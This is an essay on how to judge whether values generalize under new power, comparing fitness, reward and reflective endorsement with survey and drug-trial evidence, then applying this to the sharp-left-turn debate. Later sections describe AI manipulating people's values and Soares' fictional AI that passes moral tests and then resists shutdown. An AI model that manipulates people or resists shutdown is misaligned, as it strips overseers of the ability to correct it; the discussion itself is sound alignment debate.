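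One good reply is that many verdicts don't depend on where reflection ends. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now, whatever else those selves disagree about. An observer can turn this into a scoring rule. If nearly all of a hundred reasonable ways of reflecting would lead to condemning Irena's arrests, she fails, and if they split evenly, reflection doesn't settle the matter. Deciding which ways are reasonable still involves a value judgement, but a smaller one than choosing a single judge.

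Another reply is that good reflection corrects itself. A commenter on Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* guesses that the basin is wide if people are careful enough. Someone who checks her thinking for errors, including errors in her idea of what counts as bad reasoning, might remove mistakes faster than she adds them. The commenter thinks it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about particular values. This reply is plausible where reasoning has gone wrong in a recognizable way, such as by ignoring evidence. It helps less with Ana and Ben, who may have made no mistake that either could identify.

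A reader of Carlsmith's 2021 essay argues that betting on convergence can do harm even if reflection has no single end point. Someone with firm convictions could lose them by deferring to a process that leads somewhere arbitrary, and by her present standards that would be a loss. The reader therefore rejects the argument that the bet is harmless because, without a single end point, no outcome is better than another.

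### When the change also alters the judge

Ten years of power produced Irena's approval of the arrests, so her approval is poor evidence that those years went well. Carlsmith makes the general point with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that wants only more paperclips. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he might well later describe the brainwashing as the moment he realized what matters.

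Milder cases are harder to judge. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her would call it a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live.

The simplest answer is to let the earlier person judge, given an accurate forecast of what she will become. This protects the altruist from the novel, but it also counts moral progress as corruption whenever the earlier person would object to it. For example, it would have protected a slave owner from a book that turned its readers into abolitionists, if he disliked the thought of losing his slaves.

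A better reply is to examine the process. Carlsmith considers a possible test, that persuasion loses legitimacy if it would have worked whatever its content. An orator whose technique works equally well for any conclusion gives his audience no reason to accept the one he picked. The test isn't decisive, because a child's attachment to her hometown fails it, since she would have become attached to whatever town she grew up in, and few people think of that as manipulation. The egoist novel passes, since its effect depends on what it says. But the test does apply to Irena, whose advisors' praise should count for nothing if they would have praised her whether she had jailed the journalists or protected them.

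A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* proposes that when two groups of people disagree, we see which one a third person would support if that person were slightly more intelligent than either group and had the facts and memories of both. The commenter also suggests a tie-breaker for people who spend their lives stimulating their own pleasure centres, which is to trust someone's judgement less if a change to her mind would leave her unable to survive as a hunter-gatherer.

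The tie-breaker rules out people who would sit happily in the sun until a predator ate them. But it does so by appealing to fitness, which is a poor guide to what people would endorse on reflection, so it can also give the wrong answer. Someone who became unable to kill an animal after years of moral reflection would be a worse hunter, so the tie-breaker could count against her even though her judgement might be excellent.

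### What surveys and experiments can measure

We have no direct evidence of what an idealized person would endorse. Most available studies ask actual people, before or after some change, so they cover only the schoolteacher and the governor.

Smoking has some of the clearest data. Brenna VanFrank and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, found from a 2022 national household survey that 68% of American adults who smoked wanted to quit. About 53% had tried in the past year, and about 9% had succeeded. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2004), in *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries*, surveyed more than 8,000 smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90% agreed that they would not have started if they could live their lives again.

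Smokers can tell an interviewer that they want to quit without risking anything. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that returned their deposits after six months if a urine test showed that they had stopped smoking. Otherwise the money went to charity. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. Some who declined may have wanted to quit but doubted that they could, so 11% is a low estimate of how many endorsed quitting, while the 68% from interviews may be a high one.

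Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) measured behaviour directly in *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and a randomly chosen group could also use it to set themselves daily time limits. They weren't paid to set limits, but having the option cut their use of Facebook, Instagram and other distracting apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who fully approved of their habits would have had no reason to set limits. The economists combined this result with the effects of separately paying people to cut down, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though that figure depends on their model.

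People can approve of their own choice and still dislike the situation that made it sensible. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) asked more than 1,000 American students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everybody else stayed online. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the students would have paid an average of $28 and $10 to have other students' accounts deactivated along with their own. A student who scrolls every evening because her friends do may endorse scrolling as the best response to their behaviour but disapprove of the whole arrangement, and her hours online would show only the endorsement.

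Family size can be judged by what people would endorse, as well as by measures of fitness that count low birth rates against humans. For *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) commissioned an online survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Among people over 50, 31% said they had fewer children than they wanted. In the survey, 39% named money as a reason for having, or expecting to have, a smaller family than they would like.

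This doesn't make small families a failure of values. A couple who wanted three children and could afford only one may completely endorse their wish for children, and lacking the means to act on it isn't misgeneralization. For the childless couple with the dog, the survey suggests asking whether they wanted children. They have a complaint about their circumstances if they did and couldn't afford them, but if they never wanted any, they may fully endorse the life they have.

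All these studies measure people's regret or approval of a particular habit or outcome, given the information they already have. The smoking figures show a wide gap between current smokers' values and what they endorse. They don't show how wide the gap was before the first cigarette, so they are weak evidence about generalization, although few teenagers set out to become dependent. They also don't show what smokers would think after learning much more. A smoker who wants to quit because she overestimates the risk might be content to continue once she knew the real one, and a contented smoker might decide he wants to quit.

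Informing people and giving them time to think comes closer to idealized reflection. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to read balanced briefings, question experts and argue in small groups. On most of the proposals that had sharply divided the parties, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, while a control group changed much less. This mildly supports the idea that people's views would converge on reflection. But the experiment lasted only one weekend, under careful supervision, and none of the participants had just gained power over the others.

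### Why reports of endorsement are unreliable

People can sincerely defend views that they don't hold. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish city and asked them to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form. A hidden layer of paper then replaced two statements with their opposites but left the ratings in place. When participants read out their answers and explained them, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

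The trick shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a lasting commitment. The governor's speech about order could be sincere, articulate and largely a product of the position she happens to be in. The trick is not evidence that people have no moral values, since someone can lack a firm opinion about surveillance and still love her children.

People also seem to underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. People at each age predicted less change than people a decade older reported. Most of the research compared different people instead of following the same ones, so faulty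 memories of the past may explain part of the difference. Even so, the schoolteacher's confident statement that power would never change her is weak evidence that it wouldn't.

A third bias affects what people count as their real values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) asked participants about people who had changed their behaviour. Participants were more likely to say that a change revealed the person's true self if they considered it an improvement, and liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes did so, in line with their politics. Someone who says "deep down, people are good" may therefore be attributing good traits to the true self and bad ones to circumstances. If researchers scored endorsement by asking people whether their values reflect who they really are, this bias would raise the score.

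### Values under new power and new arguments

In 2018 Dai described how even well-behaved AI systems might damage human values. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and he sees no reason to expect human values to lack this weakness. An AI that tried to help could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could also offer pleasures that some people can't resist, or produce extremely persuasive but wrong moral arguments.

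His other concern is deliberate manipulation. An AI that tries to change someone's values can easily check whether it has succeeded by seeing whether the person now behaves as the AI's owner wants. Protecting that person is harder, because a protective AI must distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

Critics have replied that people have safeguards that a simple image classifier lacks. One pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very unlike those in which humans evolved. People can notice that a situation is strange and slow down. Another trusted instinct more than reflection, because people who follow a grand theory may conclude that they should kill a whole class of people, even though the idea instinctively repels them.

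Dai accepts that the two can check each other, but he doubts that the check would survive heavy pressure, and he cites Nazism and cults as cases where it failed. He also gives an example in which instinct is nearly useless, because it formed among people and animals. A player discovers that creatures in a computer game have evolved and seem to be conscious. She must decide whether she may shut the game down if she saves it first, and whether it matters if she never intends to restart it or if identical creatures are living on another computer. Playing safe by running the game forever could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

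*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* adds that people's habits of reflection can themselves be bad. Some people have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, some reward certainty with status, and many powerful people prefer advisors who agree with them. Kelly See and colleagues (2011) found some support for the last point in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*. In four studies, including a survey of professionals and their co-workers, people with more power relied less on advice. A powerful person who ignores advice loses some of the information that the endorsement test requires.

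Many experiments on the psychology of power rely on brief exercises, such as remembering a time when one felt powerful, and some well-known results have failed to replicate. Bargaining experiments provide firmer evidence. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 37 papers and found an average offer of about 40%. In the dictator game, the other player cannot reject the offer. *Dictator Games* (Christoph Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred studies and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average, and 36% of them gave nothing.

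These averages come from different sets of experiments, but Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994) found the same pattern when they ran both games with real money in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*. Some of the generosity people show in ordinary bargaining evidently depends on the other side's power to refuse. Having unchecked power may have exposed values that the threat of rejection had hidden, rather than changed anyone's values in the few minutes a game lasts. Nearly two thirds of dictators still gave something, so the result doesn't prove that unchecked people become ruthless. Dividing small sums in a laboratory is also a very different situation from an emergency law.

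### Who makes the optimistic claim

Few writers explicitly claim that human values would generalize well by the standard of idealized reflection. Pope is optimistic about how values form within a lifetime, which is a claim about reward. In the comments on his essay, Nora Belrose says that people seem pretty well aligned with learning the things that contributed to fitness in ancestral conditions, such as cooperation and a fear of death. That is a claim about what selection favoured. Both claims could be true of a person who would reject some of her values after thinking them over.

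The closest thing to a direct defence is one commenter's guess that reflection corrects itself if people do it carefully. Dai replies that almost nobody is studying how to be careful in this way. In a later comment, Dai says a solution seems to need a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, one convincing enough that everybody ends up agreeing with it.

Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would converge on similar values a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks that a great many humans, given control of the future, would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, and he treats how much to mistrust them as a question to debate case by case. Doing better than a paperclip maximizer is a much lower standard than acting mostly in ways one would endorse on reflection.

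A more everyday argument for optimism is that most people are comfortable leaving the world to the next generation without knowing what it will come to value. But nobody has ever been able to refuse, and parents who feel comfortable about their children's future may be underestimating how much values will change, like the people who expected to change very little in the next ten years.

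## Which baseline fits which question

Fitness, within-lifetime reward and reflective endorsement can each give a fair score, but for different purposes. Before using one of them, an observer can run four checks:

- She fixed the baseline before she knew the outcome.
- The baseline does not depend on the thing she is judging.
- She can measure it in the new conditions.
- It answers the question that someone asked.

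### Why each check matters

An observer who chooses how to describe a value after seeing the result can count almost any result as a success. Suppose a woman who grew up with dogs emigrates, loses interest in them and takes up birdwatching. An observer who wrote down "love of dogs" before she left has to record a failure, but one who waits a year can decide that her childhood taught her to love animals and record a success. If she had taken up gardening instead, the observer could have chosen "love of living things" and still recorded a success.

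Nobody wrote down a baseline for human evolution 100,000 years ago, so the observer has to derive one from earlier facts, such as which gene variants were spreading. Several baselines may fit those facts. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines a designer called Ev who built early humans to have high fitness, and we can't tell from her design whether she would count descendants without DNA. When the earlier facts fit two baselines, the observer should report the score under each.

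Independence matters because a baseline that changes with behaviour will always be close to it. A man who decides every evening that he had wanted to do whatever he did that day will never find that he acted against his wishes, however much he changes. Irena, the governor who after ten years in office approved of the arrests she ordered, had a milder form of the same problem.

An observer who can't measure a baseline in the new conditions will measure a substitute. Researchers who study reward, for instance, count lever presses, visits or survey answers. A substitute that works well in the old conditions may fail in the new ones. For example, the hours a woman spends with her dog are a reasonable sign of affection while her evenings are free, but not once she has two jobs.

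A baseline can pass these three checks and still be useless. For example, a town that needs an honest treasurer could count each candidate's children. The count is easy to make, nobody can adjust it afterwards, and it doesn't depend on the candidate's honesty, but it doesn't help predict who would steal.

### Matching questions to baselines

Fitness is the right baseline for asking whether a system produced by selection adopts the selection criterion as its own goal. The best measure of fitness is relative frequency, because that is what selection among genes favours. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Byrnes separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that such a system will not necessarily want what it was selected for. Humans are an example, since most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness. The second is that such a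 system could not possibly want it, which is false if even one person is trying to maximize her own fitness.

These answers show what can happen, but not how often. As Pope points out, the human species evolved only once. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter on his essay, suggests also looking at other animals, since the theory of reinforcement learning began partly as a description of animal behaviour. Other animals could show how closely inherited drives track fitness. But none of them can understand fitness, so they can't show how often a creature that understands the criterion would adopt it. Byrnes won't estimate how likely a trained system is to fail its criterion catastrophically until he knows what kind of learning algorithm produced it, and he considers evolution too unusual to help with the estimate.

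On the continuity reading, within-lifetime reward is the baseline for asking whether values formed by a training signal last as a person's abilities grow. Fitness can't settle this question because it was never part of the signal that trained any one brain. There is also much more evidence about within-lifetime learning. Pope notes that there are billions of people, each with slightly different reward circuits and surroundings, and that researchers can watch them learn and even run experiments.

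But people's abilities grow only modestly. The commenter wolajacy objects that humans differ little from one another in cognitive ability, while evolution covers a much wider range that extends down to ants. A shop assistant who becomes president gains a great deal of power but thinks with much the same brain. The evidence also comes only from creatures with human reward circuits. Another commenter asked Pope about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up among people. Pope replied that it would probably learn to value very different things from a human with the same experiences, because its circuits would reward different things.

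A good score for continuity also doesn't mean that the values are good. A man would score well if he learned to enjoy humiliating people as a boy, because his friends laughed whenever he did it, and still enjoys it now that he is rich and fifty.

The endorsement baseline is therefore the one to use when deciding whether a person can be trusted with more power, and the observer has to name the judge. The most useful judge in Irena's case is Irena while she is still a schoolteacher, given an accurate account of what the arrests would achieve. The province is about to give her the emergency law, and the years in office she is judging haven't yet shaped her opinion. If she would disapprove of what she is going to do as governor, the province has a reason to limit her powers, even if she would be content as governor.

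Someone's approval of how they would use power is not enough reason to give it to them, because people can endorse terrible things. A general who has always believed that his country should rule its neighbours may learn every relevant fact, think carefully and still approve of his conquests. He scores well when judged by his own endorsement, but his neighbours would be foolish to trust him. Anyone who hands over power therefore also has to decide whether they can accept what the other person would endorse. They have to rely on a forecast, since nobody can observe how a person uses power they don't yet have.

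### A claim that could not have been false

Pope argued that people's values have a lot in common with what they found rewarding. Joachim Bartosik objected by asking what target human learning is supposed to have. As far as he could see, people learn their values from their surroundings, including other people, and "human values" is simply the name for what they learned. If so, we learn nothing from observing that humans learned human values.

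Bartosik also considered whether the target is whatever parents and society try to teach, but he saw problems with that too. He didn't know how often the teaching succeeds, and values seem to change noticeably over time. Societies have also had many generations to test different methods on learners who hardly changed.

The objection is correct about the claim as he stated it. It would also apply to anyone who defined the target of learning as whatever behaviour the reward circuits tend to produce, since no behaviour could then miss the target. But in the dog lover example, Pope uses the affection that someone showed while growing up to predict what she will want once she has far more influence over the future. That prediction could be false, because she might turn out not to care whether dogs exist.

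The claim becomes empty again if its supporters use her later behaviour to infer what she learned. Before the change, they have to describe the value and say which later behaviour would count against the claim.

### A target that moves to where the arrow landed

Nora Belrose replied to Bartosik that the aim of human learning is "kind of indeterminate", but she thought the closest thing to one was learning whatever contributed to fitness in the ancestral environment. This includes cooperation, sex drive, fear of death and a taste for sugary and fatty food, and people do well by this standard. Even a man who ruins his health by eating ice cream has the taste for sugar that the target includes.

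Wei Dai replied that the real lesson seemed to be "if alignment is too hard, then lower your aim" until the target is easy enough to hit. He asked why people ended up with these imperfect substitutes for fitness, which must sometimes have reduced it even in the ancestral environment. He suggested that fitness itself, or a closer substitute, was probably too hard to instil. He granted that the substitutes were good enough until the recent arrival of things such as pornography, birth control and processed food. But he added that evolution had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that any one of them would cause a global catastrophe.

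Belrose answered that fitness is hard to teach because evidence of it is sparse and mostly arrives after death, whereas people get feedback on food, sex, love and revenge many times within one life. She argued that an evolved creature should expect its values to be easy to learn, since it would be surprising if evolution had relied on ones that were hard to learn. She concluded that evolution suggests alignment should be easy.

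Dai pointed out that some people's values do concern the very distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, seems to care about avoiding "astronomical waste", the loss of value if humanity fails to use the resources of space. He can hardly have learned that directly from frequent feedback during his life. Belrose replied that people needed thousands of years of cultural development even to conceive of a long future they could influence. Developers wouldn't have to wait that long, because they could train AI systems to imitate the human thinking that leads to such goals.

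Her point about feedback explains well why people have the drives they have, but it doesn't answer Dai's complaint, which was about someone who wants a particular result. If a school sets out to teach its pupils to understand history but can only get them to memorize dates, it hasn't succeeded just because dates are easier to teach.

Belrose's target could still be a fair baseline for a different question, whether people today have the tendencies that helped their ancestors reproduce. But someone would have to compile the list of tendencies from evidence about ancestral life, without first looking at what modern people like. That list might include a readiness to raid neighbouring groups or to abandon a newborn in a hard year. It might also include strong tendencies that most people today lack, in which case the score would be informative.

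### The charge of retrofitting

Cannell's critics accused him of a similar move with a different baseline. He scores evolution by the success of the whole species. One critic replied that if you run a huge search, pick an extreme result and then claim that result was the target all along, the search cannot fail by definition. In the critic's view, selection was visibly a search for genes that increase their relative frequency, and humans are an extreme result of a different kind.

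Some of Cannell's wording supports the charge. In a footnote to his essay, he tells readers to distrust any definition of peak fitness that fails to pick out the species "smiling from on top a giant heap of utility". In another, he says that anyone who has a measure by which humans are a failure is deluded. Both footnotes let the outcome decide which measures are acceptable, which the check on timing is meant to prevent.

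Cannell pointed out in his defense that an intelligent species could have failed his test by ceasing to reproduce. This answers part of the charge, because his baseline could have given humans a bad score. But he may still have picked that baseline because humans do well on it.

He also argued that we can't choose the measure. He said evolution's score has to be whatever quantity the process tends to increase, and that can only be how common a replicating pattern is. But "common" can refer to the number of copies or the share of copies, and the two-gene example showed that selection can raise a gene's share while the total falls.

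Another participant offered a better defence, arguing that species-level success is not an idea invented for humans. Some species have always left more descendant species than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did. The argument passes the check on timing because it relies on facts older than the outcome. It supports species success as one thing that selection acts on, though the same participant conceded that more selection happens within species than between them.

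### Thresholds that don't match

Two people can agree on the baseline and the facts but seem to disagree because one sets a much higher threshold. Byrnes described his exchange with Cannell this way. Cannell wanted to stress that people could be far worse at passing on their genes, for example if nobody cared about children or relatives. Byrnes wanted to stress that they could be far better, for example if men paid their life savings to become sperm donors. Byrnes didn't count this as a real disagreement, since both statements are true.

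A longer exchange in the same discussion eventually reached the same point. A commenter described two possible worlds. In the fragile one, people's inherited drives lead to reproduction only while life stays fairly similar to ancestral life and people's power is limited. In the robust one, the drives keep leading to reproduction however much power people gain. The commenter thought we probably live in the fragile world and expected Cannell to choose the robust one. Cannell replied that even the fragile world would be a partial success if a few million people survived, in biological bodies or as detailed simulations.

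Cannell set the threshold so low because the argument he was answering predicts that AI will kill everyone, not that it will limit humanity to at most 1% of its potential. He is right that a threshold should match the claim under test. Humanity's survival is relevant to a claim about extinction, but it can't show that people maximize their fitness, and the shortage of sperm donors can't show that the species is close to dying out.

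A fair comparison of two baselines has to use the same threshold for both, and a mismatch is harder to notice in this case. For example, someone might say that people generalize badly from fitness, because they don't maximize it, but well from reward, because dog lovers go on loving dogs. This applies a strict threshold to fitness and a lenient one to reward. Under the strict threshold, people generalize badly from reward too, since Pope says that they don't maximize it. They arguably generalize well from both under the lenient threshold, since most people still want children.

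### A worked case: drugs that reduce hunger

Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) reduce hunger by imitating GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. These drugs are a useful test because they let people weaken a drive that natural selection built into them and that has rewarded them for eating since birth.

Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) reports that 11% of American adults currently take GLP-1 drugs to lose weight, up from 3% in 2024, and that 15% have done so at some point. The figures come from a web survey of 5,065 adults in May and June.

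The table restates the case as three claims that evidence could contradict. The thresholds are arbitrary, but they are set before scoring begins.

| | Fitness | Within-lifetime reward (continuity) | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do people adopt the criterion that shaped their hunger? | Do earlier values last when people gain the ability to weaken a drive? | Can people be trusted with this power over their own wants? |
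| Learner | The human genome | Each user | Each user |
| Old conditions | Ancestral life, when food was often scarce | Life before the first dose | Life before the first dose |
| New conditions | Cheap food and a drug that reduces hunger | The first months of treatment | The first year of treatment |
| Measure | What users hope to achieve | Whether users still pursue what they cared about before | Whether each user, before her first dose but with an accurate forecast, would approve |
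| Threshold | Most users want more descendants | Eight in ten | Eight in ten |

#### Fitness

The score for fitness is low. *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* lists reasons other than health for wanting to lose weight, such as appearance, physical comfort and the pursuit of other goals. Few people take either drug to make their genes more common, though some hope that losing weight will help them conceive. This fits the other evidence that people do not adopt natural selection's criterion, even when they have a powerful new way to change their behaviour.

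It doesn't follow that the drugs reduce fitness. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, so weight loss may lead to some additional births, though doctors advise women to stop taking the drugs before trying to conceive. For many users, the effect on births must be close to zero. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Poll finds rising GLP-1 use but persistent cost barriers*, current use is highest among people aged 50 to 64, at 22%. Few women in that group will have more children. Whether users leave more descendants is a separate question, and answering it would require comparing them with similar people who don't take the drugs.

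#### Within-lifetime reward

The drugs seem at first to be strong evidence against the maximizing reading, since millions of people are paying to want less of something that rewards them. The trials leave little doubt that the drugs reduce eating. In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, a randomized trial, people who took tirzepatide ate 72% fewer calories at a test lunch by the sixth week than at the start. Brain areas that regulate appetite also responded less to fatty and sugary foods. Participants ate less of everything, with no clear change in which foods they preferred.

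But eating less may not mean receiving less reward. Krupa (2025), in *Curbing the appetites and restoring the capacity for satisfaction*, discusses an experiment in which semaglutide reduced the appetite of mice. The drug didn't change the activity of their dopamine neurons when a cue signalled sugar, but increased it while they were consuming the sugar. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, a review of wider animal research, however, describes GLP-1 signalling as reducing the reward value of tasty food. People who lose weight may also get other rewards, such as compliments or less knee pain. So we don't know whether users end up with less reward overall.

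The maximizing reading also fails the independence check here. The drug acts on the reward system itself, so reward during treatment is partly a product of the choice it is used to judge. The continuity reading avoids this problem because its baseline is what the user cared about before her first dose.

Interviews provide some evidence about continuity. In *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, many users were relieved to be free of "food noise", or constant thoughts about food, though one no longer looked forward to meals. *Patient experiences with liraglutide for obesity and binge eating disorder* covers an older drug of the same type. One patient said that strong cravings returned when she stopped taking it, which suggests that the drug had suppressed her desire for food without erasing it.

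Cravings are a poor measure of continuity, though, because a value is something a person pursues across many situations. Suppose a man has cooked Sunday lunch for his family for twenty years. If he keeps cooking when he is hardly hungry, he was probably attached to the occasion and the company as well as the food. If he stops, an important part of his life may have depended on his appetite. A study could ask users before treatment what they care about most and check a few months later whether they still spend time on it.

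Such a study would also need to look beyond food. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* cites a randomized trial in which semaglutide reduced heavy drinking days by 13.7% compared with a placebo. Many people would welcome that, but it shows the drug can weaken desires a user never set out to change.

The continuity claim cannot yet be scored, even for food, because the measures are not good enough to set a pass mark. *Food Noise in Obesity* (Ortiz-Martínez, 2026) reviews two food-noise questionnaires and finds that neither has an established threshold for diagnosis or for meaningful change. Semaglutide's effects may also fade. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* describes a study in which the drug's advantage over a placebo in suppressing appetite was no longer statistically significant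 by week 40, though in a two-year trial it continued to reduce cravings for savoury food.

#### Reflective endorsement

People who ask a doctor for an appetite suppressant evidently want to be less hungry, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* argues that semaglutide can promote autonomy by helping people persist with goals they have already chosen, as Ritalin and some other drugs do. Some critics think it reduces autonomy, because people who lose weight with a drug don't develop self-control and resilience by doing so. Ryan and Savulescu (2025), in *The ethics of Wegovy*, dispute this argument in the case of children. For an adult, the endorsement baseline leaves the decision to the judge listed in the table. A woman who would be proud only of weight lost by willpower might not approve of the drug, while her neighbour might be glad to save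 her willpower for something else.

About three quarters of users seem satisfied with the results. In Gallup's survey, 74% of those who took a brand-name version called it effective or extremely effective, as did 80% of those who took a pharmacy-mixed version. But someone can find a drug effective and still regret taking it. These answers also come from people who were taking the drugs, so we can learn little from them about people who had stopped.

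*Weight trajectories after last tirzepatide or semaglutide prescription* cites studies in which more than half of patients stopped taking the drugs within a year. In *Real‐world persistence and dose titration of GLP‐1 receptor agonists*, which followed people with type 2 diabetes in the UK, 41% stopped within a year. If everyone who stopped had changed their mind about wanting a smaller appetite, the endorsement claim would fail.

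The reasons people give don't support that interpretation. In a late 2025 survey of 1,350 American adults by the health policy organization KFF, reported by ConsumerAffairs, 18% had used one of these drugs for some condition and 12% were still using one, so about a third of those who had started had stopped. Of everyone who had used one, 14% said they stopped because of the cost, 13% because of side effects and 5% because their condition had improved. Someone who can no longer afford the drug may still fully endorse having a weaker appetite. Someone who stops because of nausea has rejected the nausea, and might take a drug that reduced hunger without it.

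Prescription records usually can't distinguish these cases. *Persistence in GLP-1–Based Therapy Among Adults with Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes* reviewed seven studies, and only two recorded why individual patients stopped.

The judge in the table also needs to know what happens after people stop the drug. A meta-analysis cited in *Therapeutic potential of GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors in diabetic neuropathy* found that people who stopped the newer drugs regained about 0.8 kg a month and lost their advantage over the control groups after about 1.3 years. A woman who imagines a single course of treatment might approve, then hesitate when she learns that she may need the drug for many years. No survey here presents that full forecast to people before their first dose, so it is unclear whether eight in ten would approve. However, users' reasons for stopping give little sign that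 they want their old hunger back.

A high score would show that people can be trusted to weaken one of their own drives, with a doctor's supervision and the option of stopping. We would learn very little from it about how they would use power over other people, since Irena could make excellent decisions about her appetite and still imprison 200 critics.

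## Where the sharp-left-turn argument and its critics use different baselines

Both sides of the sharp-left-turn dispute use humans as evidence about AI. They mostly judge an AI system by *developer intent*, meaning what the people who train it want it to do, which adds another standard to the three baselines for people. Each argument therefore needs a baseline for people, a standard for AI, and a reason to think that the human result predicts the AI one.

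### The case for a sharp left turn

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection trained our ancestors on one strict criterion, fitness.
2. Human abilities later carried over to things as remote from ancestral life as landing on the Moon, but people never came to pursue fitness for its own sake.
3. The world corrects false beliefs, but not a goal that matches the criterion in training and departs from it elsewhere.
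4. AI training resembles natural selection in these respects.
5. Therefore, once an AI's abilities carry over far beyond its training, they will carry over further than its alignment.

For people, the baseline is fitness and the threshold is strict, since anyone who doesn't explicitly pursue fitness counts as a failure. Yudkowsky places the distribution shift late in what he describes as a 50,000-year rise. He notes that people broke away from fitness when contraception and other new technology arrived in one burst, too fast for selection to respond. Taking up farming, some 40,000 years into that rise, had not immediately led to such a break. He expects a sharp gain in an AI's abilities to overturn many of its developers' assumptions at once in the same way.

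Soares reaches the same conclusion with an argument that depends less on evolution. He starts from the premise that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so capable systems end up thinking in similar ways. He compares this to sliding into a well. But he argues that no similar force pulls a system's goals towards what its developers want. He adds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to survive, which works against whatever training made it accept shutdown.

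Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly, so the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI masters new fields and begins to resist shutdown. Soares therefore doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might some gains in ability without a left turn. But he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which makes his prediction hard to test in time.

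Soares sets a far more lenient threshold for AI than for people, calling an AI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Humans fail a test of whether they eat only for the sake of fitness, but this doesn't show that an AI would fail a test that permits anything short of mass death. Even if evolution were a perfect model of AI training, the argument would still need the premise about survival to get from the first result to the second.

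The pessimistic essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* doesn't use the comparison with evolution, so refuting that comparison would not affect its argument. The essay argues that neural network training tends to find simple solutions, so a network that acts smart in training will probably act smart elsewhere, but one that acts in line with human values in training is less likely to keep doing so elsewhere. Its main concern isn't that AIs will be confused about what their supervisors want.

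### The replies from Pope and Millidge

In one of his two arguments, made in 2022, Pope used learning within a human life as his guide to AI. He inferred that an AI's values should stay about as close to its training as people's values do to their rewarded experience. His baseline is within-lifetime reward on the continuity reading, and the shift is a large gain in power during one life. To meet his threshold, a dog lover must still want dogs to exist after that gain. She doesn't have to maximize her reward, which Pope concedes people don't do.

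In 2023 Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn. To repeat what happened to humans for the same reasons, he says, a developer would have to do three things:

- create a learner inside the training process whose own objective leaves out what the developer wants
- give it billions of times more optimization power than the process that created it
- let it run without supervision

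He compares this to a car maker fitting landmines as hubcaps. AI researchers have experimented with training processes that contain an inner learner. In one well-known method, the inner learner used only 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer process, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learner's computing power.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AI systems do AI research or because they improve their own training data. He expects alignment to hold in either case. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and expects none of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance to conflict catastrophically. He made this forecast without running experiments, and urged researchers to test such pairs. He considers AI-made training data the riskier route, because feedback loops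 could carry a system away from values compatible with human ones.

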